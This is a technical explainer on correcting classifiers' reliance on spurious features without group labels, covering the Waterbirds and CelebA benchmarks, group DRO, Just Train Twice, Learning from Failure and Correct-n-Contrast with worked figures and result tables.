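# Correcting a classifier's reliance on spurious features without group labels

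## Spurious features, groups and the places where group labels are used

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as the type of bird in a photograph. It learns from labelled examples and picks up any feature that helps to predict the label, including features that help only because of how people gathered the examples. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays. Such a network can score well on scans from the same hospitals and fail on scans from other hospitals. Researchers call this shortcut learning, the subject of the survey *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) defines a shortcut as a feature that predicts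 the label in training but not after conditions change in use.

Much of the literature instead uses the term "spurious feature" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the true labelling. A core feature determines the label and stays predictive when the spurious correlation no longer holds. For a bird classifier, the core features are the bird's shape and plumage, and the background is spurious.

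### Waterbirds

The standard test case is an artificial one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a collection annotated by species, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has these counts:

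| Bird and background | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |

A classifier could ignore the bird and answer "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background. It would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, compared with 76.8% for always answering "landbird". The background predicts the type of bird more reliably on land, where 98.4% of the birds are landbirds, than on water, where 85.2% are waterbirds.

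Trained networks do use the bird as well, but they make more mistakes when the background doesn't match it. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way and measured its accuracy on each combination of bird and background. It recognised 96.3% of waterbirds on water but 72.6% on land, and 99.3% of landbirds on land but 73.3% on water. Sagawa and colleagues controlled which bird went on which background, so differences in how hard the birds are to recognise probably don't explain gaps this large.

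### Groups, ordinary training and worst-group accuracy

A group consists of the examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Group labels identify the group each example belongs to. The training data already includes class labels, so an annotator only has to add the value of the spurious feature. A minority group is a small group in which the spurious correlation does not hold. In Waterbirds, the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

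Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This average weights each group by its size. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training examples, so a model that misclassifies all 56 of them loses only slightly more than one percentage point of training accuracy.

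Average accuracy on similar test data has the same blind spot, which is why this literature reports worst-group accuracy. For a classifier f and a set of groups 𝒢 it is

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \text{ in group } g\big)$$

that is, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95.0% on the training set and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

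### Group DRO

With group labels for every training example, the obvious remedy is to train for the worst group directly. Group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimization") replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups. Write L_g for the average loss over the n_g training examples of group g; group DRO then looks for the parameters that make the largest L_g as small as possible:

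$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \, \max_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

The name comes from an equivalent goal, which is to guard against test data that mixes the groups in any unknown proportions. The goals are equivalent because the mixture with the highest loss consists entirely of the worst group. To train the model, Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight for each group. At each step they raise the weights of groups with high loss, rescale all the weights to sum to one, and scale each example's update to the network by its group's weight. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

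On large networks, group DRO also needs something to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. A ResNet-50 trained to convergence classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, including those from minority groups, yet its worst-group accuracy on the test images was 60.0%. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, ERM and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of only 41.1% when trained this way. Sagawa and colleagues therefore restricted the network, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping early. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while ERM fell to 6.7% and 25.0%, because a restricted network misclassifies some training examples and under ERM those are the rare ones.

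After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%. Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an upper bound on the performance to expect from methods without training group labels. This is a reasonable benchmark, although group DRO's test accuracy is not a mathematical limit. Alavi reports a method that beats the group-label methods on Waterbirds by editing the images, but it needed a ready-made library of the right kinds of edit.

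### The other benchmarks

CelebA has 162,770 training images, and the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. The training set has 1,387 blond men, 22,880 blond women, 66,874 non-blond men and 71,629 non-blond women. Papers disagree on which groups are minorities. Liu and colleagues include non-blond women, the largest group, because they go against the association of women with blond hair. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, use the smaller group within each class, which makes non-blond men a minority. Blond men are the only group that is both small and contrary to the correlation.

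In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the classifier decides whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The spurious feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence, because the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often added a negation to make a contradiction. This gives six groups, the smallest of which is entailment with a negation word (1,521 of 206,175 examples).

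CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that the classifier must label as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. Hill and colleagues found that 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

Colored MNIST is a small synthetic dataset of coloured handwritten digits. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes a set-up in which each image has a binary label that depends on its digit. The label is flipped at random for 25% of the images, and the colour is then chosen to correlate with the resulting label. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time, and in training one that uses the colour does better. In the test set the agreement between colour and label falls to 0.1,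 so a classifier that learned the colour is mostly wrong. The training data are divided into two environments of 25,000 images each, which are subsets that differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label. Methods for invariant learning, which seek a predictor that works the same way in all environments, use this division in place of group labels.

Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments differ more than you would expect from their shared use. The last two columns below, calculated from Hill and colleagues' group counts, compare the accuracy of always guessing the most common class with that of the best possible rule that uses only the spurious feature.

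| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Commonest class | Spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 33.4% | 38.1% |
| CivilComments (merged groups) | 269,038 | 12,731 | 88.7% | 88.7% |

Waterbirds is the only one of these datasets in which the spurious feature nearly solves the task by itself. In CelebA, most women and most men are not blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for either gender. But only 2.0% of men are blond, which is rare enough to hurt a classifier's accuracy on them. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues recognised blond hair in only 47.2% of blond men. In MultiNLI, 76.1% of the examples with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7.1% of all examples contain one.

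Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a formal scheme to divide the datasets similarly in *Change is Hard*. They find a spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA but not in MultiNLI or CivilComments. In those two text datasets they find attribute imbalance instead, meaning that some values of the attribute are much rarer in training than others. A method that depends on the model taking a shortcut may work less well there.

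### Class imbalance

Unequal class sizes are a separate problem from unequal group sizes, although most of these datasets have both. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set, blond people 15% of CelebA, and toxic comments 11% of CivilComments. MultiNLI has three classes of equal size but very unequal groups.

Class balancing gives every class equal weight by dropping examples of the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often or raising its weight in the loss. It needs only the class labels. In Waterbirds, dropping landbirds at random until 1,113 remain, as many as there are waterbirds, would leave about 1,057 on land and 56 on water. The background would still match the bird 95% of the time. Waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% to 2.5% of the data, so balancing the classes also changes the group proportions somewhat. When a method is said to work without group labels,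 part of its gain may come from class balancing. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) raised this issue in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* after observing substantial imbalances in the common benchmarks.

### Flaws that affect comparisons

CivilComments exists in two versions. Liu and colleagues take eight identities separately, combine each with toxic and non-toxic, and report the worst of the resulting 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Hill and colleagues merge the identities into a single yes-or-no feature and get four groups. The two worst-group accuracies measure different things. For the ERM model of Liu and colleagues, the worst of the 16 groups was toxic comments that mention Christians, at 57.4%. The merged version pools those comments with toxic comments about the seven other identities, which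 can hide low accuracy on one identity. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the four merged groups and scored it on the 16, which makes the comparison uneven even within *Just Train Twice*. The dataset also varies in size, with Yang and colleagues listing 148,304 training comments, slightly more than half the number in Hill and colleagues.

Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong. One likely source is CUB itself. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) reports an earlier check that found about 4% of CUB's species labels to be wrong. Hill and colleagues cite *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) for the incorrect labels but use the uncorrected ones, as is standard. Such errors matter most for methods that look for examples a model gets wrong, because these methods can't tell a mislabelled bird from a hard one.

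The Waterbirds validation set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, to have enough rare examples to measure. The background-only rule is therefore right on 600 of the 1,199 validation images, about half. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in practice a validation set would usually be a random sample of the training data, and that its skew would probably make choosing settings harder and noisier. They also weight the groups as in the training set when they compute average test accuracy, so an average of 97% on Waterbirds describes accuracy on data where the background-only rule is mostly right.

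The ERM baseline also varies between papers. Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 60.0% or 63.7%, depending on the tuning, and Liu and colleagues report 72.6%. A method that reaches 85% is therefore 25 points above the lowest of these baselines but only 12.4 points above the highest. Kirichenko and colleagues assign the four Waterbirds group sizes to the wrong groups, giving 3,498 for waterbirds on water.

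### Three places where group labels can enter

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and the training set is the most expensive one to label. For CivilComments, someone would have to mark every identity that each training comment mentions. The labels don't have to be perfect, however. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four real groups, compared with 86.7% using the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

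Group labels can also be used in a held-out set, which the network does not see in its first round of training. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ERM, freeze everything except its final linear layer, and fit a new final layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large. Building that set requires group labels, but for far fewer examples. Hill and colleagues follow common practice in setting aside a fifth of the Waterbirds training images for this purpose, while for CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments they use half of the validation set.

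The third place is the validation set used for model selection, which means choosing the learning rate, the regularization strength, when to stop training and any settings a method adds. Researchers in this field commonly keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which they need group labels to compute. Although these labels aren't used to fit the model's parameters, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group information matters most for model selection and much less during training. Liu and colleagues found that the methods they tested lost most of their advantage when they chose settings by average accuracy instead.

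"Without group labels" can therefore mean different things. *Just Train Twice* uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues tune it on a validation set that has them. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that all the earlier methods they review, including those that infer the groups, tune on validation data rich in minority examples. Yang and colleagues list Just Train Twice and the last-layer method of Kirichenko and colleagues among methods that do not know the attributes in training, while Alavi lists both among those that need group annotations for training or validation. By default, Alavi's own experiments use no group labels in training or model selection.

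Group information can also enter an experiment without group annotations. Hill and colleagues note that earlier experiments with class-balanced last-layer retraining, which needs only class labels, took the Waterbirds held-out set from the validation data. Half of the birds in that data appear against a background that doesn't match their class, because Sagawa and colleagues knew the groups when they built the set.

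## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group DRO raises the weight of whichever group currently has a high loss. Without group labels, we can't compute a group's loss, but we can still compute the loss on each example. A classifier that relies on the background will have high losses on birds whose background doesn't match, so a high loss is a clue to group membership. CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice all use this clue, but they differ in which model supplies the losses and how often they update the weights.

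### CVaR DRO

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which here means the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. CVaR DRO minimises that average and ignores the other examples. Written as a choice of weights w over the n training examples, the objective is

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad w_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i w_i=1,\;\; w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

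This protects unlabelled groups because of the cap on the weights. Spreading the weight evenly over a group of n_g examples gives each a weight of 1/n_g, which the cap allows if the group has at least αn examples. The maximum weighted loss is therefore at least as high as the average loss of the worst such group, so reducing the maximum lowers an upper bound on that group's loss.

The bound can be very loose. To cover the 56 waterbirds on land, α has to be about 1.2%, and the objective is then the loss on the 56 hardest images, whatever group they come from. Liu and colleagues tuned α to 20% on Waterbirds, which is 959 images. The mix of groups in the hardest 20% varied widely during training, and the set sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the best α equalled the share of blond men, but the resulting set contained only 13% of them. Although the method directly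 targets the worst case, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 72.6% to 75.9%.

### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, take the losses from a separate network that they deliberately train to rely on the spurious feature. This reference model and the final model learn side by side. For each small batch of training examples, the method does the following:

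1. It updates the reference model with a loss that favours examples the model already gets right.
2. It gives each example a weight that compares the losses of the two models.
3. It updates the final model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, multiplied by these weights.

The loss in the first step is the generalized cross entropy. If p_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, the loss and its gradient are

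$$\text{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

where CE is the ordinary cross entropy, −log p_y, which the formula approaches as q goes to zero. The factor p_y^q shrinks the influence of examples that the model gets wrong. With q = 0.5, an example with p_y = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence, and one with p_y = 0.04 keeps 20%. Whatever the network picks up first therefore becomes more and more dominant, and if that is the background, the network never has much reason to learn the bird.

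The weight in the second step is

$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

with f_B the reference model and f_D the final one. Suppose the reference model gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 of being a waterbird and the final model gives it 0.6. The losses are 2.30 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.82. For a landbird on land with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, the weight is 0.09.

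Nam and colleagues tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, in which 99.5% of the training images had the usual colour for their digit. On test images with equal numbers of every digit-colour combination, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for group DRO. This is average accuracy over the combinations, whereas group DRO optimises for the worst one. On a five-class version with the same 99.5% correlation, however, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) reported in *Correct-N-Contrast* that the method's worst-group accuracy was zero, the same as for ERM.

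### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) separates the two models in time. Liu and colleagues argue that interleaved updates tend to destabilise training, and that ordinary training produces a usable reference model without any deliberate bias. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reference model with ERM for T epochs, that is, T passes through the training data.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
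3. Build a new training set that repeats each example in E λ times and includes all the others once.
4. Train a second model on this set with ERM, and use it as the final classifier.

Up to a constant factor, the second model minimises

$$J(\theta,E)=\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

With λ = 1 this is ERM. A simple consequence of the formula helps in reading the experiments. If the reference model misclassifies a share e_g of group g, the total weight of that group grows by a factor of

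$$1+(\lambda-1)\,e_g$$

The method therefore shifts weight between groups only as far as the reference model's error rates differ between them.

On Waterbirds, the tuned settings were T = 60 and λ = 100. Liu and colleagues report that the error set had a recall of 87.5%, so it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its precision was 19.1%, so those 49 were 19.1% of the set, which implies a total of about 257 images. The paper also gives each group's enrichment, which is the group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. Enrichment was 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. These figures give the counts below, which add up to 258 because of rounding. The weights assume that the published error set comes from the tuned run.

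| Group | Training images | In error set | Error rate | Weight with λ = 100 | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% | 4,907 | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 37.5% | 7,015 | 23.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 12.9% | 14,521 | 47.9% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 3,894 | 12.8% |

In the original data, waterbirds make up 85.2% of the birds on water and 1.6% of the birds on land. After upweighting, they make up 67.4% of the weight on water and 55.8% on land. The background is still slightly informative, but it can't improve a classifier's guesses on its own, because "waterbird" is now the best guess on either background. Matching the bird to the background, which was right for 95.0% of the original images, is now right for 60.7% of the weight. Always guessing "waterbird" is right for 64.0%, and the second model has to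 use the bird itself to do better than that.

JTT has also raised waterbirds from 23% of the data to 64% of the weight, so it has reversed the class balance along with the correlation. The new training set has 30,337 entries instead of 4,795, which makes each epoch about six times as long.

### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets and chose all settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. A later section discusses this dependence on group labels. The first five rows show worst-group accuracy on the test set.

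| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Gap between ERM and group DRO closed by JTT | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |
| Average accuracy, ERM | 97.3% | 95.6% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
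| Average accuracy, JTT | 93.3% | 88.0% | 78.6% | 91.1% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap on average, from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all of it on CivilComments. Average accuracy falls by a mean of 4.2 points across the four datasets and by 7.6 points on CelebA, where group DRO loses 2.7 points.

When Zhang and colleagues reran JTT on Waterbirds, they got a lower worst-group accuracy than Liu and colleagues, 83.8%, but their ERM baseline was also lower, at 62.6%, so JTT closed about the same share of the gap (78%). Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 89.3%, twice the drop that Liu and colleagues found.

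The argument for JTT is that the reference model relies on the spurious feature, so its errors fall mostly in the minority groups, and giving those errors more weight changes what the second model learns. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

### Does the reference model rely on the spurious feature?

A first model relies on the spurious feature only when that feature is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping the two features in Colored MNIST. They first trained a network to name the digit when 99% of the images had the colour usually paired with their digit. Its accuracy was 50.3% on images whose colour was independent of the digit, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. They then trained a network on the same kind of data to name the colour, which made the digit the spurious feature. The correlation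 did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%.

When the spurious feature was easier to learn, the loss on images that fit the correlation fell quickly to zero, while the loss on the others first rose and came down only later. Errors therefore indicate group membership best during a period early in training, and JTT has to stop training the reference model within that period. Liu and colleagues varied T on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

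If T is so large that the reference model fits every training image, the error set is empty and the second model is just another ERM model. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general weakness of two-stage methods, because the second stage cannot correct whatever went wrong in the first.

A reference model can also be too accurate without having memorised anything. Nam and colleagues replaced the generalized cross entropy with ordinary cross entropy, which let the reference model learn part of the digit as well as the colour. With a 99% correlation between colour and digit, the final model's accuracy then fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% of plain ERM. The original reference model was useful because it did little better than random guessing on images with an unusual colour. JTT works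 with ordinary cross entropy, but it also stops training the reference model early and, on Waterbirds, penalises large parameters very strongly.

The error rates in the Waterbirds table suggest that this was enough, because the background made a large difference for both kinds of bird. The reference model misclassified 87.5% of waterbirds on land but 12.9% of those on water, and 37.5% of landbirds on water but 0.1% of those on land. Still, it misclassified only 118 of the 240 images in the minority groups, while a classifier that used only the background would have misclassified all 240 and none of the rest.

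Papers sometimes support this premise with weaker evidence, such as how often the reference model's output matches the spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues report 94.7% for Waterbirds and 84.0% for CelebA. If they measured this on the training images, the Waterbirds figure is very little evidence, since a perfect bird classifier would match the background 95.0% of the time. The CelebA figure is more informative because a perfect hair-colour classifier would match gender on only 55% of the training images (blond women and non-blond men). A model whose output matches gender 84% of the time must therefore be using gender or something close to it.

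### Do its errors fall in minority groups?

On Waterbirds, fewer than half of the training images that the first model gets wrong come from the minority groups. The error set contains 118 images from the minority groups and 140 from the majority groups, and nearly all of those 140 are waterbirds on water. The errors are easier to understand by class than by group, since 185 of the 258 are waterbirds, which make up 23% of the training images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gets so many waterbirds on water wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class.

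Class matters even more on CelebA. The error set included 94.7% of blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of the set. Blond women, for whom the correlation holds, made up about 76%. The error set was therefore roughly 86% blond, compared with 15% of the training set.

CivilComments is the extreme case, with an enrichment between 8.48 and 8.58 for toxic comments about each of the eight identities and no more than 0.09 for any group of non-toxic comments. Since about 11% of comments are toxic, an error set of toxic comments alone would have an enrichment of about 8.8. The reference model must have labelled almost every training comment non-toxic, whoever the comment mentioned, so its errors contain almost no information about identity beyond the class label, which was already available. With the tuned λ of 6, upweighting raises toxic comments from 11% to about 42% of the weight, so JTT here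 amounts to an indirect form of class balancing. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing matches group DRO on this dataset. The 95% of the gap that JTT closes on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence for the argument about spurious features, although it is the method's best result by that measure.

MultiNLI's three classes are equally common, so class size can't cause the errors. The error set looks poor here because, although it contains 67.1% of the worst group (neutral sentence pairs with a negation word), these pairs make up only 2.2% of the set. Dividing recall by enrichment puts the whole set at about 30% of the training data, or some 63,000 examples. The reference model gets most of these wrong for reasons unrelated to negation.

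By the formula above, the effect of upweighting depends on how the error rates differ between groups, so low precision matters less than it seems to. On MultiNLI, the reference model misclassified about 67% of neutral pairs with a negation word, 35% of entailments with one, and 6% of contradictions with one. With the tuned λ of 6, the weights of these groups grow by factors of about 4.4, 2.7 and 1.3. Among examples with a negation word, contradictions' share of the weight falls from 76% to about 53%. This weakens the shortcut considerably but doesn't remove it, since contradictions are only about 36% of the weight among examples without a negation word. The partial correction is consistent with the partial gain in worst-group accuracy, though it doesn't prove that the correction caused the gain.

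In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how noise in the error set affects JTT. On their five-class Colored MNIST, they gave JTT the true colours in place of a reference model's output, then replaced each one at random with probability p. Worst-group accuracy was 78.4% with no noise, 70.2% with p = 1%, 53.8% with 10% and 43.6% with 25%. Only 0.5% of the images go against the correlation, so even 1% noise adds more false entries to the error set than there are true ones. With 25% noise, only about 2% of the entries are true. At that level, JTT's accuracy is 35 points lower than with no noise but far above ERM's, which is zero, because images with an unusual colour are still several times as likely as the rest to be in the error set.

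### Does upweighting change what the second model learns?

To see which properties of the error set matter, Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%. The error set's effect therefore seems to depend mostly on how many images it contains from each group, and little on which images they are.

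Removing all the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, even though the spurious correlation holds for these images. If λ stays at 100, their total weight falls from 14,521 to 1,057, and waterbirds then make up only 13% of the weight on water backgrounds, compared with 56% on land. This reverses the correlation, so a model trained on these weights could learn to associate water with landbirds.

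Replacing the majority-group images in the error set with random majority-group images also caused a significant drop. Unlike the swap within groups, this replacement changes the number of images from each group. Three quarters of all majority-group images are landbirds on land, so a random draw of 140 would contain about 108 of them and 32 waterbirds on water, instead of the error set's 4 and 136. Most of the extra weight that JTT gives to waterbirds would then go to landbirds.

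Liu and colleagues used true group labels to upweight every example that goes against the correlation, which is the set a perfect reference model would select on the usual account of the method. Surprisingly, worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but well below JTT with its flawed error set. Class imbalance seems to explain the gap. On Waterbirds, upweighting waterbirds on land and landbirds on water by a factor of 19 would make the background useless for prediction, but landbirds would still make up 77% of the weight. On CelebA, nearly all the examples that go against the correlation are non-blond women, so upweighting them makes blond hair even rarer in the weighted data. JTT does better partly because its reference model also makes errors on the rare class, which the theory behind the method doesn't require.

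Liu and colleagues also asked whether the error set has to stay fixed. They retrained the method on Waterbirds while recomputing the error set from the second model every K epochs, tuning the settings again for each K:

| Epochs between updates | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | Never (standard JTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% |

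Updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy, but updating it every 50 epochs gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than never updating it. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a fixed error set appears critical. Once the second model starts to get the upweighted examples right, a frequent update removes them from the set, and the spurious correlation returns to the training data. This helps explain why CVaR DRO, which picks its hardest examples afresh at every step, gains so little.

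Even when the weights are right, the second model still depends partly on the spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues examined the last hidden layer's outputs in networks trained on Waterbirds. In the ERM network, these outputs separated images more by background than by bird type. JTT made the bird types easier to separate, but the outputs still depended to some extent on the background.

### Correct-n-Contrast

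Zhang and colleagues' Correct-n-Contrast acts directly on the representations. Like JTT, it starts with a regularised ERM model, but it uses that model to guess the spurious feature of every example, including those the model gets right. The guess comes from either the predicted label or a clustering of the model's last hidden layer, and clustering worked better.

The second network then learns by comparison. For each training example, called the anchor, the method draws two sets of other examples:

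- positives, which have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction from the reference model
- negatives, which have a different label but the same prediction

If the anchor is a waterbird on land that the reference model calls a landbird, the positives are waterbirds that it calls waterbirds, mostly on water, and the negatives are landbirds that it calls landbirds, mostly on land. The training loss pulls the anchor's representation z towards those of the positives z⁺ and away from those of the negatives z⁻:

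$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_m^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{m}\exp(z\cdot z_m^{+}/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(z\cdot z_n^{-}/\tau)}$$

Here τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the cross entropy and this loss averaged over the positives. The background can't help the network make the anchor more similar to the positives than to the negatives, because it tends to differ between the anchor and the positives and to match between the anchor and the negatives.

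Zhang and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. Within a class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most a constant times the distance between its groups' representations, plus a sampling-error term that shrinks as the groups grow. This gives a reason to reduce that distance, but the bound can be too loose to predict the size of the gap. For a group of 56 examples and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 73% of the highest possible loss.

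The experimental support is stronger. Correct-n-Contrast reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. In the same experiments, JTT reached 83.8% and 81.5%, and group DRO reached 89.9% and 88.9%. On CivilComments, Correct-n-Contrast did no better than JTT (68.9% compared with 69.3%), and its average accuracy was lower (81.7% compared with 91.1%). The JTT reference model's errors on this dataset carried almost no information about identity, so a method that relies on similar guesses may well have little information about the groups there.

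Most of the gain comes from the choice of comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues drew positives and negatives by class label alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.3%, about the level of ERM. In the experiment with noisy colours, the method was less sensitive than JTT to a bad reference model, but its accuracy still fell from 80.6% with no noise to 53.2% with 25% noise.

### Does difficulty track group membership?

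All of these methods use difficulty as a proxy for membership in a minority group. A coreset is a small part of the training data chosen to replace the whole, usually by scoring every example by difficulty. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested on ten datasets whether such scores also identify the examples that go against a spurious correlation.

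How well a score identified these examples depended on where it came from. The EL2N score measures the distance between a trained model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, so it is close to the signal that JTT uses. It did much better than chance on all five datasets in the main comparison. A score that counts how often a model learns an example and then forgets it was less reliable. A random ordering has an average precision equal to the share of examples being sought, which is 4.7% on Waterbirds and 30.4% on a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The forgetting score reached 23.9% on Waterbirds but only 35.9% on the cats and dogs. Scores based on distances between a pretrained network's features were close to chance on the more realistic datasets. It is therefore reasonable to look for these examples using the errors and losses of a model trained on the task, but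 not using unusual appearance alone.

A good signal did not guarantee a robust classifier, however. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained models on 40% of each dataset, keeping the classes as equal in size as the data allowed, and selected examples by EL2N score, at random, or at random with true group labels to balance the groups. These are the worst-group accuracies on the four datasets from the JTT experiments:

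| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% | 60.5% | 77.4% |
| Random, groups balanced | 83.3% | 71.1% | 57.6% | 72.0% |
| Hardest | 74.6% | 38.3% | 46.0% | 63.0% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 79.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

The Waterbirds results fit the argument for JTT, but on the other three datasets the hardest examples did worse than a random selection. On CelebA, the Waterbirds pattern is reversed. CelebA has only 24,267 blond people, too few to fill half of a 40% subset, so every subset contains all of them and the selections differ only in which non-blond people they keep. The hardest of these are probably people whose hair looks nearly blond, and a model that trains on them without the clear cases may predict "blond" too rarely. JTT avoids this problem because it keeps all the easy examples at their normal weight, so the coreset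 results are only indirect evidence about JTT.

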